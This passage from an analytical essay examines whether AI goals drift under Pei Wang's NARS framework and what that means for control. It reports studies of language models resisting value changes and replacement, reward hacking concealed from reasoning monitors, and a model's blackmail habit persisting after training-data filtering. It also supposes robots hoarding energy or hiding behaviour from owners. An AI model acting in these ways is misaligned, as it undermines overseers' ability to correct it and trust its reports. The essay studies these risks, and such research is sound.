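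The check must trace a derived goal all the way back to an original goal, because two derived goals can support each other in a circle. For example, the robot might have the goal of clearing the dock so that it can charge, and the goal of charging so that it can clear the dock. Each goal has an active parent, but neither serves anything the owner asked for.

Wang's objection to such records is weaker than it first appears. The Oxford paper, excerpted in *[link] Pei Wang*, says that a system cannot keep "a complete record of the goal derivation history", but the robot needs only the current links for the goals it still holds. Since its memory has a fixed size, the designer can limit both the goals and the links. If the robot runs out of room for a goal's links, it can drop the goal. This would sometimes discard a useful goal, so the designer would be giving up some flexibility in return for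 control.

Looking up parent goals would still not catch the error in the noon delivery example, where the robot charges for too long while the delivery goal is active. To catch it, the robot would have to work out whether more charge helps now, and that reasoning takes longer than a look-up. The reasoning can also use only the robot's own beliefs. Suppose the robot believes that the goods lift is the fastest way upstairs but does not know that the lift shuts down at six. At one minute to six, "enter the lift" would pass every check, and the parcel would be stuck between two floors overnight.

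### Protecting a few goals

One reader of the dialogue asked why builders could not fix an attitude in an AI more firmly than evolution fixed instincts in animals. NARS already has fixed parts, including its grammar and inference rules, so a designer could add a short list of goals that the system cannot revise or forget. The 2020 design already supports part of this, because each task has a quality that sets a minimum for its priority.

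Storing the list takes very few resources. Using it takes more, because a protected goal may be dormant when it matters, and to prevent that the system would have to consult the list before every action. If each check took a hundredth of a second and the robot acted ten times a second, checking would use a tenth of its time. A robot that had to act at once might not have time for even one check, and would have to choose between acting without checking and waiting.

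This method protects the original goal best, since the goal stays in memory at full strength and can influence every decision. But it protects only the sentence that states the goal, and in NARS the meaning of a sentence's terms depends on the system's experience. A robot could keep the goal "serve people" for years while its idea of what serves people gradually changed.

Ben Goertzel (2024) expects fixed parts to fail for a different reason. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, he argues that a system with some fixed and some adaptable parts will often adjust the adaptable parts to get around the fixed ones. It could also ask, bribe or bargain with people or other AI systems to change the parts it can't change itself. This worry is most serious for a very capable system whose acquired goals conflict with the protected ones, and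 much less serious for a delivery robot that can't edit its own code or offer anyone anything in return for editing it.

### What limited knowledge rules out

A designer could also combine these methods by protecting the delivery goal, reserving time for it, and rechecking the derived goals that influence the robot most. Under AIKR, this would make the system slower and lose some useful goals, but it could still keep the original goal in control of the robot's behavior.

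AIKR does rule out a guarantee that goals derived from the original goal will help achieve it. A system can derive a harmful means from a good end and a false belief, and with insufficient knowledge it can't identify all its false beliefs. Wang is right about this, and it refutes any promise of proven safety in an open world. But the robot stuck in the lift still has its original goal and took the lift to achieve it. It failed out of ignorance, and a designer who wants to prevent such failures should improve the robot's knowledge.

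Wang can reply that checking derived goals takes longer as the range of tasks grows. A robot in one building might need only a few hundred derived goals, while a system that has to handle anything might need millions, so at the same speed and with the same share of its time spent on checking, it would take far longer to check them all. He could add that a system that limited its goals enough to check them all would be less general. This is a good reply, but it describes a trade-off between generality and control, and a designer can choose how much of one to give up for the other.

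### One goal that keeps changing

Someone might try to rescue the idea of a top-level goal by combining everything the system wants into one, which Wang accepts is possible. One way to write the combination is

$$G_t = \sum_i w_i(t)\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ measures how fully the system achieves goal $i$, and $w_i(t)$ is the weight of that goal at time $t$. Suppose a robot's weights on Monday are 0.6 for deliveries and 0.3 for charging, and by Friday they are 0.2 and 0.7. The remaining 0.1 belongs to a goal that its plans do not affect. One plan would deliver every parcel and leave the battery half full, while another would deliver half the parcels and fill the battery. By Monday's weights the first plan wins, 0.75 to 0.60. By Friday's weights the second wins, 0.80 to 0.55.

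The robot has a single combined goal on each day, but the goal differs between the two days. To protect Monday's goal, it would have to calculate that goal and use it to judge the coming changes. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation requires this, but NARS doesn't do it. A designer could describe the robot more abstractly, as always pursuing whatever its current goals require, but that description would be true however much the goals drifted.

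The desired state $D$, which gives desire-values their meaning, has the same weakness. The symbol is fixed in the formulas, but it stands for whatever would satisfy the system's goals at the time. Anyone who wants to know what the system is trying to achieve therefore has to look at its current goals.

A designer could change this by giving $D$ fixed content, such as "the owner has confirmed that the parcel arrived". The system would learn from experience which events lead to that state, and those beliefs would remain open to revision. Its measure of success would be fixed even though its knowledge was insufficient, which AIKR does not rule out. Wang and Hammer leave $D$ unspecified because they want the system to be able to take on any goal.

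### Goertzel's metagoals

Goertzel looks for a middle course between goals that never change and goals that change without limit. He would give the system a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. In the simplest version, each change in the goals has to be smaller than the one before it:

$$d(G_{t+N}, G_t) < c \cdot d(G_t, G_{t-N}), \qquad c < 1.$$

Here $G_t$ is the system's set of goals at time $t$, $N$ is the interval between comparisons, and $d$ measures how different two sets of goals are. If the first change has size 1 and $c$ is 0.8, the tenth is smaller than 0.14, and all the changes add up to at most $1/(1-0.8) = 5$.

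The mathematics comes from theorems about fixed points, which are values that a procedure leaves unchanged. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 3 turns 10 into 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on towards 6. The fixed point is 6, because halving it and adding 3 gives 6 again. The results approach 6 from any starting number because each step halves the distance between any two numbers. Goertzel treats a self-modifying AI as a procedure of this sort, which turns the probabilities of the system's possible states, including its goals, into the probabilities for a later time. He argues that the metagoal would make the procedure shrink differences on average, so the system would settle into a stable pattern.

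Goertzel expects it to keep fluctuating slightly because the environment keeps disturbing it, as with a damped spring that someone keeps tapping. He offers proof sketches but no experiments, and he lists seven ways the argument could fail. For instance, the disturbances may be too strong, or the measure $d$ may miss the differences that matter. The metagoal may also gradually lose its influence as the system learns and modifies itself. This is Wang's problem applied to the metagoal, which is also a goal. Goertzel's more elaborate versions apply the same shrinking rule to the metagoal and to $d$.

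A single resting place is also a problem for anyone who wants to preserve a particular goal. The halving procedure ends at 6 whether it starts from 10 or from 1,000. If an AI's development had the same property, a robot that began with deliveries and a robot that began with patrols would end up with the same pattern of goals, whatever their owners had asked for. Goertzel counts having several possible resting places as a failure, but a designer who wants the starting goals to make a lasting difference needs more than one. The inequality alone is more helpful because it limits the total change and lets different starting points lead to different results. But it compares each change only with the previous one, so once disturbances keep the changes from shrinking, small steps could carry the goals far from where they started.

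Goertzel also describes "moderated goal evolution", in which the goals may keep changing indefinitely at a modest pace. One version relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists under certain conditions but gives no simple way to reach it, so the system would need more computing power to search for a suitable pattern. He suggests that a system might allow gradual change in ordinary conditions and return to strict stability when things become too uncertain. He doesn't think the problem has a full solution that is both general and realistic, and he aims to influence how an AI develops without guaranteeing the result.

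### An agent that chooses from a list

*La VIDA* (Addison, 2024) describes a working program with a narrower solution. It imagines a household robot, Alfred, that loses its family on a sea voyage and arrives on a deserted island. Alfred's assigned goals no longer make sense, since there is no floor to vacuum, and it has to find others. The program gives Alfred an identity profile of roles, beliefs, personality traits and ten basic values, and ranks possible goals by their usefulness and fit with the profile. A separate record of successes and failures affects later choices.

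To test the motivation system, Addison ran the program 100 times with it and 100 times without it, pursuing up to seven goals per run. The version with the system accumulated more utility overall, but it had six goals to choose from on the island, while the other had only three in the family home. The difference may therefore come from the longer list or the different setting. Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and acknowledges that they could be due to the program's starting values, such as the utility of each goal. Addison's journal article, *La VIDA* (2025), reports the same kind of comparison and concludes only that the results "suggest" a benefit.

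The list of goals matters more to Wang's argument than the profile does. Alfred can adopt only goals that someone wrote down for it, so its goals can't drift beyond the list, however much its experience changes their ranking. NARS can build a goal out of any belief, so it has no such limit. La VIDA shows one way to bound drift, but it gives up the openness that AIKR requires.

### Language models that lose track of a goal

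Recent experiments on language models have tested whether a temporary means can displace an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In one test, it also had instructions to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, and to switch back once the fund had reached a certain size. The danger, which they call "intrinsification", is that a system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. This is close to what Wang calls alienation.

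Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs of the switching tests, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. When the researchers added messages urging the models to favour profit and asked them at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini named the wrong one in a large majority of runs. Across the models, drift was greater through inaction than through action, as they were more likely to keep old high-emission shares than to buy new ones.

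The assigned goal stayed in the models' instructions throughout, so these models drifted without losing access to it. Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing parts of the transcript. When they replaced the profit phase with one long meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of random replies. They concluded that the models tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

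Newer models do better, but not in every test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gave seven later models or variants the goal of maximising profit and put them under pressure to favour the environment. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 rounds. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had first pursued low emissions for 32 rounds as a temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten rounds. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares left over from the old one. The models recovered much more easily in a simulated emergency room, where the task was to order a queue of patients.

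These results support Wang's claim that a means can take over from its end, but count against his claim that this is inevitable. The best models kept an assigned goal through a long task with limited information, and stronger wording of the goal reduced drift under pressure. The evidence applies only partly to NARS. A language model drifts by continuing a pattern in a transcript, whereas a NARS program would drift because it stores a desire-value and does not update it when the parent goal disappears. Each test also lasted only one task, and the models learned nothing permanent during it, whereas Wang's argument concerns a system that keeps learning across tasks for as long as it runs.

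### Language models that resist being changed

Other experiments address the opposing view that an advanced AI would protect its goals. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to do so. Of these results, this one supports goal preservation most directly, because the models were defending values they had acquired in training.

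A related finding fits the theory less well. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to resist replacement by a better successor, and that telling them to be honest, helpful and harmless made no clear difference. Calling the successor a "competitor" raised the bias by 5 percentage points. Calling it a "finetuned version" of the current model, meaning one adjusted by further training, lowered the bias by 8.7 points in a standard model and 16.5 points in one that reasons before it answers. These models responded to whether the successor sounded like a continuation of themselves, whereas an agent protecting its goals should want to know what the successor would pursue, since further training can change that.

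*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a test that could separate the two explanations. A maintainer asks a model to approve permanently ending one of five things: its long-term objective, its stable preferences, its exact parameters, its stored memory or the archive of its earlier versions. Everything else stays the same, including performance and running costs. The paper predicts that the model will defend whichever of these five it has learned to regard as itself. Bostrom's argument implies that any agent with final goals about the future will defend the objective, no matter what it regards as itself.

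NARS has no built-in preference for keeping its goals, but it could derive one. If the delivery robot came to believe that parcels arrive only while "parcel delivered" is among its goals, it could reason backwards and adopt the goal of keeping that goal. Bostrom's argument would then apply to NARS as ordinary means-end reasoning. But like any derived goal, the new goal would have to compete for processing time, and it could fade or persist after the deliveries it was meant to protect had ended.

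## Do competing goals keep dangerous ones in check?

A NARS program might derive some goals whatever its owner had asked for, and keeping its present goals is only one of them. Omohundro and Bostrom expect almost any advanced agent to protect itself and gather resources too, which could bring it into conflict with people. Wang thinks a NARS-like system would be safer, mainly because such goals would have to compete with all its other goals.

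### Why so many goals favour survival and resources

Omohundro argues that an AI with harmless goals can still be harmful. A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels has a reason to avoid damage, because it cannot deliver them if it is broken, and to collect energy, because more energy lets it deliver more. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that a system might protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing one would matter less. Each copy would usually still aim to survive, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of the other copies'.

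Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent that does not value its own life still has a reason to survive if it has a goal that extends into the future and might be able to help achieve it.

Even a modest final goal can give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check and recheck the count, as long as checking used up nothing it valued. He also says that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to gather or use resources, or for one that faces equally powerful competitors. Today's delivery robots, for example, have no easy way to gather or use more resources.

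### Wang's two replies

In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang agrees that a general-purpose system will very likely derive goals of this kind, but he calls this "only half of the story" because a system that wants resources also has other goals to consider, so it does not have to pursue resources at all costs. He points out that all people have some goals that would endanger themselves or others if pursued without restraint. He would therefore let such goals form and try to prevent them from becoming dominant. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a robot needs to be able to form goals such as keeping its battery charged to remain useful.

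In a separate reply to Bostrom, Wang doubts that systems with different experiences will converge on such goals. A robot that draws its power from an overhead cable might never learn that batteries matter. He also objects to Bostrom's premise that a superintelligence would be more likely to achieve its final goals. More computing power and experience would not make a machine omniscient, so it would still fail to achieve some of its goals.

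This second reply is weaker. Bostrom claims convergence only across a wide range of situations, which allows experience to matter. Under AIKR, all systems of Wang's kind also share the experience of always being short of processing time and memory. If a system learns that something relieves the shortage, it has a reason to want more of that thing, and failing at some of its goals makes the reason stronger.

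In their 2020 design for OpenNARS, Wang and colleagues give the system measures of "well-being", which tracks whether its body is working as expected, and "busyness", which tracks how short of time it is. The system tries to keep well-being at its maximum and busyness near the middle of its range. A robot built this way would have goals about its own condition before it derived any goals, though these would not take priority over the rest.

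### When the other goals agree

Wang's first reply assumes that a system's other goals will oppose the dangerous one. But a charged battery helps with delivering parcels, patrolling the building and watering the plants. If Bostrom is right that acquiring resources helps with most goals, giving a system more goals may add more support for acquiring resources than opposition to it.

In NARS, each errand that requires a charged battery can add support to the desire for one, and that desire can persist after all the errands are over. Bostrom's paperclip agent would stop gathering resources once doing so no longer served its final goal, but a NARS program might continue, because a goal that began as a means to many others could become a lasting goal in itself.

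People do something similar with money. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues explain that in the human brain, things that predict a reward become rewarding themselves. They consider this a powerful shortcut for creating goals, but think it seems "inherently dangerous" in a machine. They note that people pursue wealth, and even collect stamps, while their neighbours go hungry. These people have many other goals, but competition among those goals has not prevented this.

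The battery example shows how quickly the support grows. One errand gives charging a desire-value of (0.9; 0.405), and the robot acts when the expected desirability exceeds 0.7. Suppose more errands arrive, and the robot's belief about each one rests on separate evidence. The last column of the table gives the number of opposing goals that would bring charging back below the threshold. Each opposing goal has its own evidence and, like "corridor quiet", gives charging a desire-value of (0.2; 0.16).

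| Errands that need charging | Confidence | Expected desirability | Opposing goals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 27 |

The expected desirability of charging stays below 0.9, because more errands raise the confidence but leave the frequency at 0.9. An original goal with the desire-value (1.0; 0.9) scores 0.95, so charging cannot overtake it here. This limit depends on the robot's beliefs. If charging had helped every time, the frequency would be 1, and charging would pass 0.95 with the twelfth errand.

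Even below the ceiling, charging has an advantage. An original goal such as "parcel delivered" can affect the robot's movements only through particular steps, and most of those steps serve a single errand. Suppose the robot has good evidence, (0.9; 0.9), that driving to room 12 will get a parcel delivered there. Driving to room 12 then has an expected desirability of 0.79. If the robot can also charge directly, five errands give charging an expected desirability of 0.81. *A General Theory of Intelligence* says that the goal with the higher desire-value wins a conflict, so the robot would charge first. That is often right, but the robot would also charge first when the parcel was urgent and the battery had enough power for the trip.

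### What could hold a useful goal back

The simplest restraint on a goal is achieving it. In *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010), a goal's desire-value falls sharply once the system finds that the desired event has already happened. In the 2020 design, the task's priority falls too. These rules work well for a goal such as charging a battery, which ends when the battery is full, but they do much less to restrain a goal such as "more spare energy" or "more memory", which the system can always take further.

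The 2010 specification contains another restraint. Before the system pursues an event, it considers whether it knows a way to bring the event about:

$$p\,(d - 0.5) + 0.5 > t$$

Here $d$ is the expected desirability, $p$ is the plausibility of success and $t$ is the threshold. With ten errands supporting it, charging has a $d$ of 0.85, so the robot needs a plausibility above 0.57 to act. The plausibility requirement would stop a delivery robot from trying to take over a power station, however useful that might be, because the robot knows no way to do it. But this protection depends on the robot's lack of ability, so it weakens as the robot learns to do more. The 2021 rule from Hahm and colleagues does not include plausibility.

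Opposing goals can also restrain charging, but the table shows that they may have to outnumber the errands. This is partly a fault of the notation, since the deduction formula gives little weight to a belief with a low frequency. Suppose the designer instead wrote noise as one of Xu's anti-goals, and the robot believed with truth-value (0.8; 0.9) that charging makes noise. If the system pooled the resulting aversion as evidence against charging, two such anti-goals would outweigh ten errands, whereas the old notation requires thirteen opposing goals. How well competition restrains a dangerous goal can therefore depend on how the designer writes the objection to it.

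A direct instruction is stronger still. If the owner told the robot that a charged battery was undesirable, with the desire-value (0; 0.9), this would count as nine units of contrary evidence. It would take 48 errands to bring charging back above the threshold. But a robot that obeyed would soon run out of power, so the owner would do better to object to something narrower, such as occupying the dock while another robot is waiting. The owner would first have to notice that this was happening.

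Competition for processing time sets a different kind of limit. Among fifty other tasks with an average priority of 0.3, even a goal with the maximum priority of 1 gets only about 6% of the selections. But a broad goal produces further goals, such as finding a dock, clearing it and guarding it. With twenty of these at an average priority of 0.5, the original goal and its derived goals would together get about 42%. A designer who watched only individual goals would miss this, because none of them would look dominant.

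### What competition does not guarantee

None of these mechanisms ensures that a restraining goal exists. The system gets its goals from its users and its own reasoning, and neither has to supply one that opposes gathering resources. For example, a warehouse robot might have a hundred goals about moving boxes and none about leaving room for people.

A system that has a restraining goal may also lose it before it is needed. A goal such as "keep the fire exit clear" might seldom come up, and goals related to charging could push it out of memory. The designer could prevent this by giving the goal a permanent minimum priority, but the goal would then stay in memory because of that protection rather than through competition.

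The rule against counting evidence twice could also fail. Wang limits how many inputs the system can list for each belief, and acknowledges that the system may therefore miss an overlap when a belief rests on many inputs. A goal that the system reaches through many long chains of reasoning is the most likely to gain extra support from evidence counted more than once.

*A General Theory of Intelligence* says that the system will try to balance its goals, rewarding promising and coherent ones and penalising those that are "exhausting and deviating". This is a tendency and doesn't guarantee that a dangerous goal will be held back. Even if no goal stays dominant forever, as Wang expects, a goal can do permanent damage in the ten minutes that it dominates.

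Alienation can also preserve goals that restrain the robot. Herd and colleagues discuss a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. Helping the poor began as a way of following God's word but became valuable in itself. Similarly, a robot might start giving way to people because its owner asked it to, and continue after the owner had left. But the goal of charging gets fresh support more often, because almost every errand gives the robot another reason to charge, while few give it a reason to step aside.

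### Goal conflict in people

In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, the psychologist Muraven (2017) proposes building machines that manage conflicting goals the way people do. He argues that having several independent goals helps prevent people from behaving irrationally or destructively. While someone pursues one goal, they have to suppress the others, and this suppression weakens with time, so the longer they work at something, the more likely they are to switch, even if they enjoy it. People also switch when they have achieved a goal, when something blocks their progress, or when they notice an opportunity to do something more important.

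Muraven expects a machine with these features to be more distractible and less efficient, but more stable and reliable. It would eventually break out of obsessive behaviour, and a badly specified goal would do less damage because there "simply is not one goal to misspecify". The paper bases this on research on people and the observation that the human system works, but reports no experiment with such a machine.

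NARS has some similar features, such as decaying priorities and random selection. But a person's fatigue grows with the time spent on one goal, while a NARS goal can regain its priority each time the system derives it again. When OpenNARS merges two copies of a task with priorities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the merged task has priority $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Two copies at 0.5 merge into one at 0.75, and a third copy at 0.5 raises it to 0.875.

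Researchers have also described influences on people that favour widely useful goals. People are more likely to choose a goal they have chosen before, and they may value an outcome more highly if it serves several goals at once. Muraven notes that the preference for outcomes serving several goals weakens when one goal stands out, which suggests that a clear, urgent task might temporarily make general-purpose means less appealing.

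A more important difference is where the restraining goals come from. Muraven thinks a small number of fundamental goals, probably innate and unchangeable, lie behind all human behaviour. They include helping others and avoiding harm, so people always have a goal that opposes a selfish impulse. Muraven would also allow a machine to have a few sacrosanct rules that override everything else. NARS has no such fixed set, and Wang does not want one. The human evidence therefore supports competition among well-chosen permanent goals more than competition among whatever goals a system derives.

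Even the human set of basic motives is not entirely reassuring, because Muraven's paper includes dominance, gaining control and increasing one's resources among them. Most people keep these motives within bounds, but they live among others of roughly equal strength who can resist them. A machine much more powerful than the people around it would have to rely far more on its internal restraints.

Muraven admits that such a machine would be hard to verify. Its goals would develop through training, so each machine might need its own tests. *Creating Complex Goals* also proposes treating goals as agents that compete to drive behaviour. It calls the process chaotic and predicts that every outcome will be slightly different, so a good balance of goals in one robot would be limited evidence that the next robot's goals will balance well.

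### A test of dominance

A long experiment with many tasks could show whether competition restrains widely useful goals. The experimenter would first list the goals to watch, such as energy, memory, access to docks and the robot's own safety. A simulated robot would then work for months of simulated time while errands of many kinds arrived and ended. The experimenter would mainly measure the share of all task selections that went to the listed goals and everything derived from them.

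That share would mean little by itself, because a robot with many errands needs to charge often. Giving the same errands to a second program with a strict goal tree would show how much of this work the errands required. If competition works as Wang hopes, the NARS program's share should stay close to the second program's as the errands become more varied. If widely useful means become entrenched, the gap between the two shares should widen with each new kind of errand and remain after the errands stop.

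The experimenter should also record how much energy the robot stores beyond what its errands need, and how often it prevents another robot from charging, because a goal can do harm even when it gets very little processing time. Repeating the runs with different numbers of restraining goals, some permanent and some allowed to fade, would show how many are needed to prevent hoarding and whether they must be permanent.

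## Are drifting goals harder to predict and steer?

Even if a robot's goals restrained one another well, its owner would still want to know what they were and be able to change them. Controlling a system can mean predicting what it will do, correcting it once it has gone wrong, or limiting the damage if its original goal was a mistake. Drift makes prediction harder. Its effect on correction depends largely on how early the correction comes, and it sometimes reduces the harm from a bad original goal.

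### What the original goals reveal

Wang's remarks in his dialogue with Muehlhauser support the case that alienation weakens control. He said that a designer has "no full control" over an adaptive system's goals, because they develop with the system's experience, which nobody can fully control either.

Suppose that whenever a robot derives a goal, it could use any of four beliefs, depending on what it has recently seen. Ten derivations in a row could then go about a million ways ($4^{10}$). A designer who knows only the original goal and the program can't tell which of these the robot will follow. If the final goal were stable, the designer could at least say what the plans were for, as Muehlhauser did with the machine playing *Super Mario Bros*. But if a means can become an end, the designer can't be sure what the plans are for either.

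Many of the million chains would lead to similar behaviour, since most ways of delivering parcels require a charged battery. The easiest goals to predict in a drifting system are therefore the widely useful ones, such as getting energy and avoiding damage. Being able to predict these goals is not very comforting, because they are the ones Omohundro and Bostrom worry about.

An observer can also look at the current goals instead of the original ones. NARS stores its goals as sentences with numbers attached, so an engineer could list a robot's ten strongest goals on Monday and make a good guess about Tuesday. The guess would soon go out of date. If the strongest goal had a 5% chance of losing its place in any given week, it would have only about a 7% chance of keeping that place for a whole year ($0.95^{52}$). Somebody would have to keep inspecting every robot for as long as it ran.

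### Readers who thought nobody should build one

Several readers of the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang accepted much of what Wang said about unpredictable goals but drew the opposite lesson. Wang had compared making an AI friendly to bringing up a child. One reader replied that if Wang was right, building an AGI "sounds like a really bad thing to be trying to do", because people are bad at educating children and an AI would also lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most adults fairly predictable. On this view, Wang's argument might be a reason not to fund research on Friendly AI, since nobody should fund the impossible, but it gave no reason to keep funding research that made AI more capable.

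Another reader wrote that Wang should either show that AIs with unpredictable goals are somehow safe or start speaking out against AI. A third thought education might be the only way to make an AI safe and still not be a good way.

Someone objected that most children grow up to be average people and very few become Genghis Khan, and was asked in reply how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. A badly brought-up delivery robot is a nuisance, and its owner can switch it off. The same uncertainty about goals matters far more in a system that people can't overpower, so the readers' case against building applies mainly to very capable systems.

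Muehlhauser had made a similar point. When Wang said that more safety would come only from more research on all the related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether scientists should therefore try to make the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier. Wang answered that nobody had the evidence or the arguments to ask other researchers to slow down for safety. One reader defended Wang by pointing out that scientists know enough about flu to tell which experiments are dangerous. The reader said that asking AGI researchers to stop was like telling Dmitri Ivanovsky, a pioneer of virus research, in 1892 not to study viruses until he knew it was safe.

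The comparison with 1892 explains why nobody could prove the danger in 2012, but that ignorance doesn't make a project safe. Wang denies that any approach can guarantee safety under AIKR. If so, a decision to build has to weigh the possible benefits against the possible harm, including irreversible harm. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he says that AI, like most other technology, is neither foolproof nor bound to be harmful, and that an intelligent species doesn't abandon research just because it may go wrong. That is reasonable for most technologies, but the readers worried that AI might be an exception. One reader gave a more practical reply, asking who could cut off the funding in a way that would stop progress worldwide.

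### Education in place of design

Wang proposes educating AI systems, by which he means controlling their experience, especially early on. In his book, a NARS system starts with a fixed reasoning core and a set of operations, such as turning a wheel. The designer can leave its memory empty or load some initial content. During "education time", the system studies prepared material or interacts only with a tutor, who may be a person or another computer. Once it is mature enough, it enters "exploration time" and learns from whatever it encounters. The two periods can alternate, so a tutor could call a working robot back for more lessons.

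The initial content could include goals in the spirit of Asimov's laws and many more detailed rules, but Wang doesn't expect these to be enough. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that a useful memory also needs priorities among its beliefs, as well as the questions and goals that make those beliefs useful. A robot might have the sentence "give way to people" in its memory but rarely use it. A tutor could take the robot through crowded corridors until it quickly considered giving way whenever someone approached. To plan such lessons, the tutor has to understand how the robot processes what it encounters.

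Other people and machines also educate the system. They reward or punish it depending on how well its goals fit theirs, and Wang thinks it acquires morality partly in this way. He admits that education also often spreads biases.

Wang told Muehlhauser that nobody could prove a good theory of education in advance. He expected researchers to learn most of it by working with "baby AGIs", as parents learn from their children. He therefore rejected working out safety before building AGI, since people who don't know how a system works can't know how to teach it. But Muehlhauser wanted to first study what people want, among other problems, and education raises that question too, because a tutor has to decide what to teach.

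Wang acknowledges that if people could fully control a system's experience, its behaviour would be fully predictable, but it could not be fully intelligent. Controlling a robot's experience more tightly therefore reduces the openness that makes it useful. Even full control of experience would not on its own make OpenNARS fully predictable, because it selects its tasks partly at random. Two copies with identical experience could still behave differently unless the engineers also fixed the random numbers.

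### A robot's upbringing and a child's

Some readers thought Wang's comparison with children made education look harder than it would be. They said a tutor could monitor an AI's thoughts directly, raise it in a controlled virtual world, and keep only the successful versions. Another reader noted that people could clone an adult machine mind, and Wang agrees. He writes that once one system is properly educated, others can start with a copy of its memory and skip their education.

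These advantages would help a tutor, who could raise a hundred robots, examine them all, and put copies of the best one to work. A NARS robot is easier to examine than a neural network because its beliefs and goals are sentences a person can read. But the tutor would still need to work out what the terms in those sentences had come to mean to the robot, and in a system with millions of goals, could read only a small sample.

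On the day a robot and its copies are released, their owner can learn about all of them by inspecting one. After a year in different buildings, they have different goals, so the owner has to inspect each one. Any fault that nobody noticed in the original was in every copy from the start.

A virtual childhood may also fail to prepare an AI for situations it meets after release. One reader compared the first release of a highly intelligent AI to a test flight with a full load of passengers, and another pointed out that an AI might behave differently once it was no longer confined. A NARS robot could do so without deceiving anyone. If it grew up in a simulated office with six workers, it would have no experience of a fire drill with six hundred, and it might derive a new goal during the drill.

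In one respect, a child is easier to educate than NARS. A reader observed that no amount of education could make people as self-sacrificing as worker ants, because their instinct for self-preservation would remain. The reader was making a point about how much of behaviour is innate, but parents also rely on innate motives. Most children already care about approval and dislike seeing others hurt, so praise and scolding can influence them. NARS starts with whatever original goals its designer supplies. Praise will influence it only if it has a goal that praise serves, so good education depends partly on good design.

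### What training has done to today's models

Nobody has tested Wang's proposal on a mature NARS system, but companies shape language models by training, and some of their results are relevant to how far developers can control a system's behaviour by controlling its experience.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google was looking for reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to earn a good score without properly doing the task. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, this share stayed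 about the same. A model's written reasoning can therefore become a poor guide to the shortcuts it takes. It may also be unreliable because, as Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write there.

A NARS program has no separate written account of its reasoning for a trainer to score, so this result doesn't carry over directly. But a NARS robot could learn something similar from a careless owner. If she scolds it only when she finds it blocking the dock, it may form the belief that charging while she is present leads to a scolding. If it also has the goal of avoiding scoldings, it could then derive the goal of charging when she is away. The owner would no longer see the problem, but an engineer who read the robot's memory might still find it.

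Choosing the lessons carefully may not be enough either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, often written by another model, the teacher. They report that removing the examples that display a bad habit often works surprisingly poorly at preventing it. Two of the habits they studied were confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For certain small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers removed both habits, but leaving the questions out did not. They still don't know which features of the remaining examples pass the habits on.

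This supports Wang's view that experience shapes behaviour, but it counts against any plan that relies on a tutor to recognise harmful lessons by reading them. It also suggests that good teaching can achieve more than censoring harmful lessons. Tracing a habit should be easier in NARS, which keeps a limited record of the inputs behind each belief.

Years of harmless behaviour by a young system would also be weak evidence that its education had worked, because a program that plays Pong or steers a small robot can't do much damage whatever its goals are. Outside inspectors could look for better evidence, but only with enough access to the system. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a review for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. They describe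 their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. An inspector with the same access to a NARS robot would have to rely on its owner's account of what its memory contained.

Researchers have begun work on something like a theory of education for today's models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework came from people who had working models to study, much as Wang expected. But it describes training by reward, and Wang thinks educating an intelligent system is very different from repeating an exercise until the system gives the right answers. A theory for NARS would have to predict how a lesson changes the system's beliefs and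 which goals it will later derive from them.

### Correcting a system that has already learned

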